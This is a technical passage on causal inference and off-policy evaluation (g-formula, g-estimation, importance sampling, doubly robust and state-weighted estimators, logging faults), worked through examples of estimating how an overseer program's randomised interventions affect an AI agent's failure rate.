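James Robins described the problem in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which deals with workers exposed to a harmful substance over many years. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, and leaving ends their exposure, so employment status predicts both later exposure and death. If past exposure also affects who leaves, a standard analysis may underestimate the harm whether or not it adjusts for employment status. Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers and found that arsenic raised their mortality, overall and from lung cancer, an effect that standard methods failed to detect.

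An overseer's log can have the same structure. Suppose every episode has two decision points. All episodes start alike, and the program intervenes at the first point with probability 0.5. The agent then reaches a state that is either risky or safe. It is risky in 60% of episodes without the first intervention and 20% of those with it. At the second point, the program intervenes with probability 0.8 if the state is risky and 0.2 if it is safe. The failure rates are the same as in the earlier examples: 60% without the second intervention and 30% with it in risky states, 5% and 10% in safe ones. The first intervention affects failure only by changing the state. The expected data from 2,000 episodes are:

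| First decision | State at the second | Second intervention | Failures there | No second intervention | Failures there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risky (600) | 480 | 144 | 120 | 72 |
| None | Safe (400) | 80 | 8 | 320 | 16 |
| Intervention | Risky (200) | 160 | 48 | 40 | 24 |
| Intervention | Safe (800) | 160 | 16 | 640 | 32 |

If the overseer never intervened, the failure rate would be $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 5 = 38\%$. If the overseer always intervened, it would be $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 10 = 14\%$. Always intervening therefore lowers the failure rate by 24 percentage points.

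The agent failed in 20% of episodes both without any intervention (88 of 440) and with two interventions (64 of 320), so the raw comparison shows no benefit. However, only 27% of the episodes without intervention reached a risky state, whereas 60% of all episodes would reach one if nobody intervened. The group without intervention has fewer risky episodes because the program usually intervened in those.

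Adjusting for the state doesn't correct the estimate. Comparing episodes in the same state gives the right effects for the second intervention, −30 points in risky states and +5 in safe ones. But the first intervention appears to do nothing, because it helps only by keeping the agent out of risky states, and the adjustment holds the state fixed. Averaged over the 800 risky and 1,200 safe episodes, the adjusted effect of always intervening is −9 points rather than −24.

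Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, point out another bias, which arises when something unrecorded affects both the state and the outcome. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and fail 50% of the time, the other half are easy and fail 10% of the time, and the first intervention has no effect on failure but makes risky states rarer. Without it, 90% of hard tasks and 50% of easy ones lead to a risky state. With it, 50% and 10% do. Among episodes in a risky state, 36% then fail without the first intervention and 43% with it. Among those in a safe state, 17% fail without it and 24% with it. An agent that is in a risky state despite early help is more likely to have a hard task, so adjusting for the state makes a harmless intervention look harmful.

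### The g-formula

Robins's 1986 solution, the g-formula, takes the steps in time order instead of putting everything into one regression. For two decisions with the state $L$ between them, the average outcome under assignments $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{l} \Pr(L=l \mid A_1=a_1)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_1=a_1, L=l, A_2=a_2].$$

The formula weights each state by how often it follows $a_1$, whatever the program did afterwards. Applied to the table, the formula correctly gives $0.6 \times 72/120 + 0.4 \times 16/320 = 38\%$ for never intervening and $0.2 \times 48/160 + 0.8 \times 16/160 = 14\%$ for always intervening.

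The second assignment can also depend on the state. Intervening first, and then again only if the state is risky, gives $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10\%$, which is better than always intervening. For a target policy $\pi$ with $T$ decisions, where $h_t$ is the history before decision $t$ and $l_t$ is the newest part of it, the formula becomes

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\text{histories}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_T, a_T] \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(l_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

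The formula requires exchangeability at every decision. Robins compared an observational study to a double-blind randomised trial in which the record of who was assigned to which treatment protocol had been lost. An experiment with randomised control actions is a trial of this kind in which the record has been kept, so exchangeability holds by design.

The practical difficulty is estimating $\Pr(l_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. With ten decisions and only two possible states at each, there are about a million histories. If each new piece of history is a customer's message or a page of program output, the analyst needs a model of everything that the customer, the agent and the environment might do next. An operator who had such a model could simulate the target policy directly.

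### Blip effects

Structural nested mean models, which Vansteelandt and Joffe trace to a 1994 paper by Robins, avoid modelling the environment. They describe only how much each intervention changes the average outcome. The quantity of interest is the blip effect: the effect on the final outcome of intervening once at a given history, under a stated rule for later interventions. In the notation of Sawarni and colleagues, it is the difference between two averages:

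$$b(h;\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y_t(1;\pi) \mid H_t = h] - \mathbb{E}[Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h],$$

where $Y_t(a;\pi)$ is the outcome if the program assigns $a$ at decision $t$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Vansteelandt and Joffe use the rule of never intervening again, which is the most common choice.

The later rule is part of the definition because it can change the size of the effect a great deal. In the two-step example, the blip effect of the first intervention is:

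| Rule at the second decision | Failure rate with the first intervention | Without it | Blip effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 16% | 38% | −22 |
| Draw at random, as logged | 12% | 24% | −12 |
| Intervene only if risky | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Always intervene | 14% | 22% | −8 |

The early intervention has the largest effect when nobody intervenes later. An operator who measured −12 in the randomised data and then turned off all later oversight would underestimate the effect of the first intervention by almost half.

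The −12 is the easiest of these numbers to estimate because the later assignments in the data already follow the stated rule. The analyst can therefore use the methods for a single decision to compare the 1,000 episodes that had the first intervention with the 1,000 that did not. The other three numbers require a correction for later assignments that the target policy would not have made.

### Working backwards from the last decision

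G-estimation makes this correction, starting with the last decision because there are no later ones to correct for. In the example, the agent failed in 192 of the 640 risky episodes with the second intervention (30%) and 96 of the 160 without it (60%). In safe states, it failed in 24 of the 240 episodes with the intervention (10%) and 48 of the 960 without it (5%). The estimated blip effects are therefore −30 percentage points in risky states and +5 in safe states.

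The analyst next subtracts the effect of each second assignment that differs from the target policy. Suppose the target policy is never to intervene. Each second intervention in a risky state lowered the expected number of failures by 0.3, so the analyst adds 0.3 to that episode's outcome. Each one in a safe state raised it by 0.05, so the analyst subtracts 0.05. The adjusted outcomes of individual episodes are no longer 0 or 1, but the analyst needs only their averages.

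Among the 1,000 episodes without the first intervention, failures rise from 240 to $240 + 480 \times 0.3 - 80 \times 0.05 = 380$. Among the 1,000 with it, they rise from 120 to $120 + 160 \times 0.3 - 160 \times 0.05 = 160$. With no second intervention, the failure rates would therefore be 38% and 16%, and their difference is the blip effect of −22 points.

For more decisions, the analyst repeats the same step back to the first. At decision $t$, the corrected outcome is

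$$U_t = Y - \sum_{j>t} \{A_j - \pi(H_j)\}\, b(H_j;\pi).$$

That term is zero if the target policy would have made the choice that was drawn at decision $j$. If an intervention was drawn that the target policy would not have made, the formula removes its effect, and if no intervention was drawn but the target policy would have made one, the formula adds its effect.

Few histories repeat exactly in real data, so the analyst needs a model of the blip effects. A common choice is $b(h;\pi) = f(h)^\top\beta_t$, where $f(h)$ is a list of features of the history, such as the type of action that the agent proposes, and $\beta_t$ holds their coefficients. G-estimation chooses the coefficients that solve

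$$\sum_i \{A_{it} - e(H_{it})\}\, f(H_{it})\, \bigl[\,U_{it} - A_{it}\, f(H_{it})^\top\beta_t\,\bigr] = 0.$$

The term in square brackets is the outcome with the effect of the current intervention also removed. With the right coefficients, its average at a given history is the outcome that would have followed without an intervention at $t$, which cannot be correlated with a random draw. The estimates are therefore the coefficients at which the correlation is zero. For example, a guess of −10 points for the effect of the second intervention in risky states would leave corrected failure rates of 40% with the intervention and 60% without it, and the two rates are equal only when the guess is −30 points.

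Analysts usually also subtract a prediction of the outcome from the bracketed term to reduce noise. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that, if the blip model is correct, the estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome predictions are correct. Because the probabilities are known in a randomised design, bad predictions only make the estimate noisier.

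The same blip effects give the policy value. Sawarni and colleagues use the formula

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,Y + \sum_{t} \{\pi(H_t) - A_t\}\, b(H_t;\pi)\Bigr],$$

which changes the logging policy into the target policy one decision at a time, starting from the last. In the example, the log contains 360 failures. Removing the second interventions adds 192 failures in risky states and takes away 12 in safe ones. Removing the 1,000 first interventions adds 220. The total is 760 in 2,000, or 38%. Every episode contributes to this estimate, including the 1,560 in which the program did something that the target policy never would.

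### When the blip model is wrong

The random draw guarantees the assignment probabilities, but the blip model may still have the wrong features. These features must capture how the effect varies with the history, and an error from omitting one at a late decision carries over to all the earlier ones.

If the analyst assumes that the second intervention has the same effect in every state, G-estimation would give −9 points, an average of −30 and +5. Correcting with this number would give a failure rate for never intervening of 29% instead of 38%, and a blip effect of the first intervention of −14 points instead of −22. The −9 is a meaningful average, but subtracting it gives wrong results because the second interventions were concentrated in risky states, where their effect was much larger than average.

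When a model wrongly assumes a constant effect, its estimate can be far from the average effect. For a single decision, Vansteelandt and Joffe show that g-estimation under this assumption converges to a weighted average of the effects, in which each history has a weight of $e(h)\{1-e(h)\}$. In the earlier single-decision design, the program intervened with probability 0.8 at the 200 risky points and 0.01 at the 800 safe ones, so the risky points would get 80% of the weight. The estimate would approach −23 points, while the average effect over all points is −2.

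Vansteelandt and Joffe see it as an advantage that the method relies on the histories where the data are most informative about the effect. They argue that the average effect over all subjects is seldom of scientific interest when some almost never get the treatment. If the effect were constant, g-estimation would have less than a third of the variance of the best weighted estimator in this design. But an operator deciding whether to intervene everywhere needs to know that intervening at safe points does harm, which an estimate of −23 does not show.

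With enough data, the analyst can check a blip model by adding features. Here, separate coefficients for risky and safe states would reveal the mistake. The check is much weaker for effects that depend on long combinations of earlier events, because few trajectories contain any particular combination. Vansteelandt and Joffe note that applied researchers rarely use these models, which they attribute partly to the heavier computation and the lack of ready-made software.

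### Weighting whole trajectories

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) extended inverse probability weighting to sequences of treatments, where treatment varies over time and earlier treatment affects later risk factors. A patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the sequence of treatments the patient received. That probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

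*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) studied how a reinforcement learning agent can learn about many policies from one stream of experience. It started from importance sampling, a classical technique for estimating an average under one probability distribution with samples from another. The technique multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions.

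For a trajectory, most of this ratio cancels. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chance of each new piece of history and the chance of each assignment. A change of intervention policy affects only the assignments, so the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid H_t)}{g(A_t \mid H_t)},$$

where $g$ is the logging policy. The analyst doesn't need to know how the environment works, or the probabilities with which the agent picks its own actions, provided that these don't change with the intervention policy. The trajectory-wise estimate of the policy value is the average of $w_i Y_i$ over all trajectories.

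For a deterministic target policy, a trajectory that matches the policy throughout has a weight of one divided by the probability of its assignments, as in the statisticians' method. Any other trajectory has a weight of 0. In the two-step example, the 120 risky episodes without any intervention each have a weight of $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$, and the 320 safe ones each have a weight of $1/(0.5 \times 0.8) = 2.5$. The estimated failure rate for never intervening is $(72 \times 10 + 16 \times 2.5)/2000 = 38\%$. Precup and colleagues also considered dividing by the sum of the weights, which they called weighted importance sampling. This is Hájek's estimator applied to trajectories. The two fields use different names for the same weights, which is consistent with Bareinboim and colleagues' description of causal inference and reinforcement learning as having developed with virtually no interaction.

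Precup and colleagues added an improvement for outcomes that accumulate during the episode. If $R_k$ is the reward between decision $k$ and the next one, later assignments cannot affect it, so its weight should not include their probabilities. The per-decision estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{T} R_{ik} \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(A_{it} \mid H_{it})}{g(A_{it} \mid H_{it})}.$$

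The per-decision estimator is unbiased for the same reason as the trajectory-wise version. Given the history, each later ratio averages $\sum_a g(a \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)/g(a \mid h) = 1$, so leaving it out removes noise without changing the expected value. If the only reward is a success or failure at the end of the episode, its weight includes every decision, so the two estimators are identical.

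Precup and colleagues compared their methods on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. The data came either from a policy that chose each action equally often or from one that chose the first action only 20% of the time. Plain importance sampling converged slowly and had high variance. Normalising the weights helped a great deal. The per-decision version did relatively well in the long run with data from the 50% policy but was slow with data from the 20% policy.

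The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, explains the difference between the two logging policies. With every decision, it grows by a factor of 1.36 for the even policy and 3.25 for the opposite policy. After ten decisions, it is about 22 for the even policy and about 130,000 for the opposite one.

The most accurate method over medium and long runs was tree backup, which does not use the logging probabilities. For actions not taken, it uses its current estimates of their value. It relies on the current state to summarise everything relevant about the past, and the experiments stored a separate estimate for every state and action. An analyst could not do the same for an agent whose history is a long and unique transcript.

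### What ten decisions cost

Sawarni and colleagues ran one experiment with 2,280 trajectories and an assignment probability of 1/2. If every trajectory in an experiment of this size had ten decision points, the chance of no intervention at any of them would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. About two trajectories would match the policy of never intervening, and there would be an 11% chance of none at all. The number of matching trajectories depends heavily on the assignment probability and on the length of the episode:

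| Decisions | Probability 0.5: matching "never" (or "always") | Probability 0.1: matching "never" | Probability 0.1: matching "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 2,052 | 228 |
| 2 | 570 | 1,847 | 23 |
| 5 | 71 | 1,346 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 795 | under 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 277 | under 0.000001 |

Suppose the agent would fail 20% of the time if nobody intervened. With ten decisions, each randomised with probability 1/2, each failure in a matching trajectory would add 45 percentage points to the trajectory-wise estimate, so the estimate could only be 0%, 45%, 90% and so on. Its standard error would be 30 points. Normalising the weights would keep the estimate between 0% and 100%, but it would still average only about two outcomes. Running the policy itself 2,280 times would give a standard error of 0.8 points.

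An experimenter cannot learn about both the policy of never intervening and the policy of always intervening by adjusting a single intervention probability. With a probability of 0.1, 35% of the trajectories would match the policy of never intervening, and the standard error would be only 1.5 points. But the chance of ten interventions in a row would be one in ten billion, so the same data would be useless for evaluating the policy of always intervening.

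Per-decision weights help if some rewards arrive before the end of the trajectory. With an intervention probability of 1/2, about 1,140 trajectories could be used to estimate the reward after the first decision under the policy of never intervening, and 71 could be used for the reward after the fifth. Only the last few rewards would be as hard to estimate as before.

### Variance or assumptions

G-estimation avoids this loss by using all the trajectories at every decision. In the ten-decision experiment with probability 1/2, suppose the analyst assumes that each intervention shifts the failure rate by a fixed amount, whatever happened before it. The analyst then estimates each of the ten effects by comparing about 1,140 trajectories with another 1,140. If the effects are small, the standard error for the policy of never intervening is about 2.8 points, compared with 30 for importance sampling,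 which would need more than a hundred times as much data to be equally precise.

The gain depends entirely on the assumption that the effects are fixed. Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time if nobody intervenes and 20% if anyone intervenes at least once, for example because a single correction makes it more careful for the rest of the episode. Nearly every trajectory contains at least one intervention, so the failure rate is about 20% across almost all the data, and each separate intervention seems to have almost no effect. The fixed-effect model would then estimate a failure rate of about 20% for never intervening, half the true rate, and its standard error would not reflect this bias.

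A better blip model would let the first intervention in a trajectory have a different effect from later ones. That model would be correct, but it would bring back the high variance. If any intervention leads to the same 20%, then only trajectories without interventions contain information about what happens without them, and there are about two of these. G-estimation uses the same data as importance sampling, but adds assumptions that extend what the data show about some sequences of interventions to others. Its result is reliable only to the extent that effects carry over in that way. The doubly robust estimators that researchers later developed for policy evaluation use outcome predictions to reduce the variance from the weights, but where almost no trajectories match, they also have little data for correcting those predictions.

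An experimenter can also evaluate a target policy closer to the one that generated the data, changing one decision and leaving the other nine to the same random draw. Nine of the ten ratios then equal 1, and no weight is larger than 2, however long the episode. This estimates the blip effect with randomised continuation without a blip model. The estimate shows whether one more intervention helps when others may follow at random, which may be enough for an operator who plans to intervene at about the same rate as the experiment.

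## Logged probabilities and doubly robust policy evaluation, from 2010

The estimators of 1952 to 2000 need the probability of every assignment, but few working systems recorded it until web companies began to do so in about 2010. These companies made millions of small choices a day, such as which article or advertisement to show, and wanted to test new rules for these choices without trying each rule on live users. Their problem has the same form as an overseer's, in that a program observes a situation, picks one of $K$ options and learns the outcome of only that option. Researchers call this one-step problem a contextual bandit, and deciding whether to intervene is the case $K=2$.

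### Replaying a news log

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, studied the main story on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, a program showed some visitors an article drawn uniformly at random from a pool of about 20, and these random displays produced about 40 million records.

To test a new selection algorithm, they fed it the records in order. If the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they kept the record, counted any click and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they skipped the record and left the algorithm unchanged. They estimated the click rate by dividing the number of clicks by the number of records kept. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already sketched the method.

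Replay works because a uniform draw matches the algorithm's pick with probability $1/K$, regardless of the visitor or what the algorithm has learned. The kept records therefore have the same distribution as live traffic. Li, Chu and colleagues proved that every possible history is as likely in replay as in a live run, so the method can also evaluate an algorithm that changes as it learns. However, one replay may not be enough. They describe an algorithm that sees its first visitor and then commits permanently to a good or a bad option, so its expected payoff is 0.5 but every run gives 0 or 1.

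With 20 articles drawn uniformly, replay discards 95% of the records. If the draw is not uniform, the evaluator must also discard some of the matches so that every option is kept at the same rate. In the earlier design that intervened with probability 0.8 at risky points and 0.1 at safe ones, replay would keep only one decision point in ten, whereas inverse probability weighting would use every match.

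Yahoo also ran a fixed selection rule on live visitors, and its click rate closely matched the replay estimate each day. To get this match, the researchers counted repeated views of an article as one visit, because live visitors who kept seeing the same winning article became less likely to click on it, a form of carryover. In tests of learning algorithms, unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page, so replay estimates and live click rates differed by a factor that varied from day to day. The factor was similar for all the algorithms, so replay could still rank them, though it could not predict their exact click rates.

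### Small random changes at Bing

Choosing actions uniformly at random often harms a system's performance too much. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) instead randomly varied the reserves in Bing's advertising system around their existing values. Reserves are thresholds that help decide which ads appear prominently above the search results. For each page, the program multiplied the reserves by a random number with a mean of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases.

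From 22 million pages, they estimated what would have happened with different reserves. They weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new setting, divided by the density under the setting that produced the data. They checked the estimates on a second group of pages with the reserves cut by about 18%, and the measured results matched closely. Comparing the main group with a third group, run without randomisation, showed that randomising slightly increased the number of prominent ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

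They also found a way to give an honest interval when some weights are huge. They set every weight above a limit to zero, instead of reducing it to the limit. Correct weights average 1, so the shortfall in the average shows how much of the target policy's behaviour the data barely cover. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$, then

$$\bar V \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; \bar V + M\,(1-\bar W),$$

where $\bar V$ is the expected value of the clipped estimate and $\bar W$ is the expected clipped weight. Take the earlier design with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01, and suppose the target policy is always to intervene. With a limit of 50, the interventions at safe points drop out. The clipped failure rate is 6% and the average weight is 0.2, so the true rate lies somewhere between 6% and 86%. (It is 14%.) More data from the same design would not narrow this range. Bottou and colleagues separate it from the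 ordinary sampling error so that an experimenter can see whether to collect more data or to change the probabilities.

### Faults between the draw and the log

All of this assumes the log is accurate. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN homepage. The service records the situation, the choice and its probability at the moment of decision, then joins the outcome to that record later. They designed it this way because of faults they had encountered in practice.

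To measure the damage from each fault, they introduced it into the first 80% of a day's data, trained a selection policy on that data, and compared the policy's estimated performance on that data with its performance on the remaining 20%. With correct data, the two figures always agreed to within 5%.

| Fault | How they simulated it | Ratio between the two figures |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows an override instead of the drawn choice | Override 10% of the choices | 3.0 |
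| The choice leaks into the description of the situation | Add a feature that marks the chosen article | 8.7 |
| A feature is missing when the policy is in use | Remove users' demographic data | 2.4 |
| Some outcomes arrive sooner than others | Move up the clicks on the top two articles | 1.3 |
| A feature changes after the choice | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |

The sizes are specific to MSN and to a policy that learns from the bad data, but the same faults distort the evaluation of a fixed intervention policy.

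Overrides are the most likely fault where people supervise a program. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to intervene at the same 1,000 decision points, but a human supervisor intervenes at half of the risky points where the coin came up against intervening. If the log records only the final action, always with a probability of 0.5, it contains 550 interventions with 85 failures and 450 points without intervention, with 50 failures. Weighting by the logged probabilities gives failure rates of 17% with intervention and 10% without. Intervention appears to raise the failure rate by 7 percentage points, although it actually lowers it by 2.

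The remedy is to keep the original draw and record the override separately. Comparing the points as assigned gives 14% with intervention and 13% without, an increase of 1 percentage point. This correctly estimates a different effect, that of the program's interventions while the supervisor stays in place. Those interventions add harm because the supervisor already covers half of the risky points where intervention helps most.

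Wrong probabilities are just as damaging. If a program stores the probability of intervening even where it did not intervene, an analyst might mistake this for the probability of the recorded choice. In the design with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, most safe points without intervention would then get a weight of 10 instead of 1.1. Small errors matter most near zero. Logging 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles the weight, while logging 0.50 instead of 0.51 changes it by 2%.

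Outcomes can also go missing selectively. Suppose half of the failures after interventions crash the agent and leave no outcome. The fair-coin experiment then shows 35 failures among 465 points with intervention, or 7.5%, against 16% without, which makes the benefit look four times as large as it is. Delays have a similar effect if failures take longer to appear than successes. The Decision Service therefore waits for a fixed time before releasing any record (ten minutes for MSN) and enters a default outcome if none has arrived by then.

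Losing outcomes does no harm if the loss is random and its rate is known. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) published a log of over 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. To save space, they kept every ad that a user clicked and a random 10% of the others. Analysts correct for this by counting each unclicked ad in the log ten times, which is again inverse probability weighting.

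### Checks on the log

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that verifying the probabilities was one of the most critical steps in their work on a search engine's spelling corrector. Their most thorough check is to log a seed (the starting number for a pseudo-random generator) for every draw, so that anyone can later rerun the draw and see whether it gives the recorded choice. A single mismatch reveals an override or a fault in the program.

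A simpler check compares how often each choice occurs with the sum of its logged probabilities. In the override example, the log contains 550 interventions, but their probabilities sum to 500. If the probabilities were correct, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 600 experiments. A related test checks whether the average of $A/e(H) + (1-A)/(1-e(H))$ is close to 2, its expected value when the probabilities are correct.

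Lefortier and colleagues recommend a general form of the earlier check on the sum of the weights, which works for any target policy $\pi$ and logging policy $g$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(A_i \mid H_i)}{g(A_i \mid H_i)} \approx 1.$$

With the misread probabilities above, the average weight for never intervening would be 7.25, which nobody could overlook.

An average below 1 can also mean that there are too few data. In the Criteo log, the average weight for a policy of choosing products uniformly at random was 0.982 for ads with one product and 0.931 for ads with two. Both 99% confidence intervals excluded 1. Lefortier and colleagues found that the average fell further below 1 the more a policy differed from the logging policy. This is probably because a few rare records should carry much of the total weight, and most samples contain too few of them. *Imitation-Regularized Offline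 Learning* (2019) reports an estimate for the uniform policy of 44.7 ± 2.1 in one part of the Criteo data and 52.6 ± 18.7 in another, because of one such rare record with a weight of 49,000. An experiment with two options and moderate probabilities has no such records, so an average far from 1 in that case indicates a fault.

The checks can also pass when the log is badly wrong. Suppose the program with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 records its overall intervention rate, 0.24, at every point. The total number of interventions is as expected, the sum in the second test averages 2 and the average weight is 1. But weighting with 0.24 gives the same misleading +15.4 points as the raw comparison. Repeating the checks separately for risky and safe points reveals the error. Selective loss is harder to detect. If the log is missing half of the failures with intervention and half of those without,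 the assignment rates barely change. An analyst can detect this loss only by counting decisions with no recorded outcome, which requires the program to record each decision before its outcome is known.

### The doubly robust estimator for one decision

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied the augmented estimator of the 1990s to the value of a policy:

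$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid H_i)\, r_a(H_i) + \frac{\pi(A_i\mid H_i)}{g(A_i\mid H_i)}\{Y_i - r_{A_i}(H_i)\}\right].$$

The inner sum is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the other term corrects it as before. Suppose the policy intervenes only at risky points, and the model predicts a 40% failure rate there instead of the true 30%, but is right about safe points. The model alone gives an overall failure rate of 12%. At the 160 risky points with intervention, it predicts 64 failures but the log contains 48, so the correction is $-16/0.8 = -20$ failures in 1,000. This lowers the estimate to the correct 10%.

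*Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) extends the formula from the average outcome to the whole distribution of outcomes, which matters to an operator who worries more about rare disasters than about the average. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) uses the doubly robust estimator to compare candidate policies on data from ordinary randomised experiments. Alves and colleagues point out that the estimator measures the value of a fixed rule. A rule that keeps learning after deployment may perform differently, and replay has an advantage for such rules.

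### Two decisions, step by step

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to sequences. Let $q(h,a)$ be a model's prediction of the final outcome if the program assigns $a$ at history $h$ and follows the target policy afterwards, and let $v(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,q(h,a)$. With a single outcome at the end, the calculation starts from $D_{T+1}=Y$ and works backwards through each trajectory:

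$$D_t = v(H_t) + \frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{g(A_t\mid H_t)}\,\{D_{t+1} - q(H_t,A_t)\}.$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$. At each decision, the one-step formula uses the corrected result from the later decisions in place of the outcome.

The two-decision example from the history of sequential methods had 2,000 episodes. The program intervened at the first decision with probability 0.5, and at the second with probability 0.8 in risky states and 0.2 in safe ones. The target policy never intervenes and fails in 38% of episodes. Suppose a roughly correct model predicts that, without a second intervention, 50% of episodes fail in risky states (the true rate is 60%) and 10% in safe ones (the true rate is 5%). This implies an overall failure rate of 34%.

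At the second decision, an episode with an intervention gets a weight of 0, so $D_2$ is just the prediction. An episode without one gets a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ in a risky state and $1/0.8=1.25$ in a safe one. For a failure in a risky state, for example, $D_2 = 0.5 + 5(1-0.5) = 3$. The 1,000 episodes without a first intervention then look like this:

| State and second decision | Episodes | $D_2$ after failure | $D_2$ after success | Sum of $D_2$ |
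|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, intervention | 480 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Risky, none | 120 (72 failures) | 3.0 | −2.0 | 120 |
| Safe, intervention | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Safe, none | 320 (16 failures) | 1.225 | −0.025 | 12 |

The sum is 380, so the average is 0.38, although the individual values are not possible failure rates. At the first decision, these 1,000 episodes have a weight of 2, and their average $D_1$ is $0.34 + 2(0.38-0.34) = 0.42$. The other 1,000 episodes, with an intervention at the first decision, have a weight of 0, so their $D_1$ is the prediction, 0.34. The average over all 2,000 is 0.38, the correct rate.

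The estimators differ in precision on these data:

| Estimator of the rate for never intervening | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights | 38% | 4.2 |
| Trajectory weights, normalised | about 38% | 3.1 |
| Doubly robust, rough model | 38% | 2.9 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 38% | 2.9 |
| Rough model alone | 34% | none, but 4 points too low |
| Running the policy in 2,000 new episodes | 38% | 1.1 |

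A rough model does nearly as well as a perfect one here, and normalising the weights achieves most of the gain without any model. Neither modelling nor normalising solves the problem of long episodes. In the earlier experiment with 2,280 trajectories, ten decisions and a failure rate of 20%, trajectory weights gave a standard error of 30 percentage points. If nothing before the end of an episode predicts failure, even a perfect model would lower this only to 27. The model removes only the predictable part of the outcome, and the rest is still multiplied by a weight of 1,024.

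### Blending the data with a model

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias to rely less on these weights. They normalise the weights at each decision, then compute a series of estimates. The first uses the model alone, the next uses weighted data for the first decision and the model for everything later, and so on up to the full doubly robust estimate. Their method averages these estimates in the proportions that minimise the estimated total error. It estimates the variances from the data, and the bias of each estimate from how far that estimate lies outside a confidence interval around the full one.

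They reported errors that were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing methods. However, the blend can detect bias only where the full estimate is precise enough. In the two-decision example, an ordinary 95% interval around 38% runs from about 32% to 44%, which includes the model's 34%, so the method would detect no bias and rely on the model. With 20,000 episodes, the interval would shrink to about 36% to 40%, which excludes 34% and reveals the error. An operator with only a few long trajectories has a wide interval, so the result mostly reflects the model's estimate.

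### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product of weights by making the stronger Markov assumption, under which the probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the current state and action. They can then weight each state by how often the target policy reaches it relative to the logging policy.

In the two-decision example, never intervening leads to a risky state in 60% of episodes, while the log has risky states in 40%. The state weight is therefore $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for risky states and $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$ for safe ones. Each state weight is the average first-decision weight of the logged episodes that reached that state, so it can be calculated without running the target policy. Of the episodes that reached a risky state, 600 have a weight of 2 and 200 have a weight of 0, which averages 1.5.

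Each episode without a second intervention now counts, whatever happened at the first decision. There are 96 failures in risky states, each with a weight of $1.5\times5=7.5$, and 48 in safe states, each with a weight of $0.67\times1.25=0.83$. The estimate is $(96\times7.5 + 48\times0.83)/2000 = 38\%$. It uses 1,120 episodes and has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 440 episodes and 4.2 points for whole trajectories. The gain is much larger in long episodes, where state weights need not grow with the number of decisions.

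In *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Kallus and Uehara combined state weights with outcome predictions. Their estimator is consistent if either the weights or the predictions are right, and it reaches the lowest large-sample variance possible under the Markov assumption if both are accurate enough. In the example, the estimator lowers the standard error to 2.5 points.

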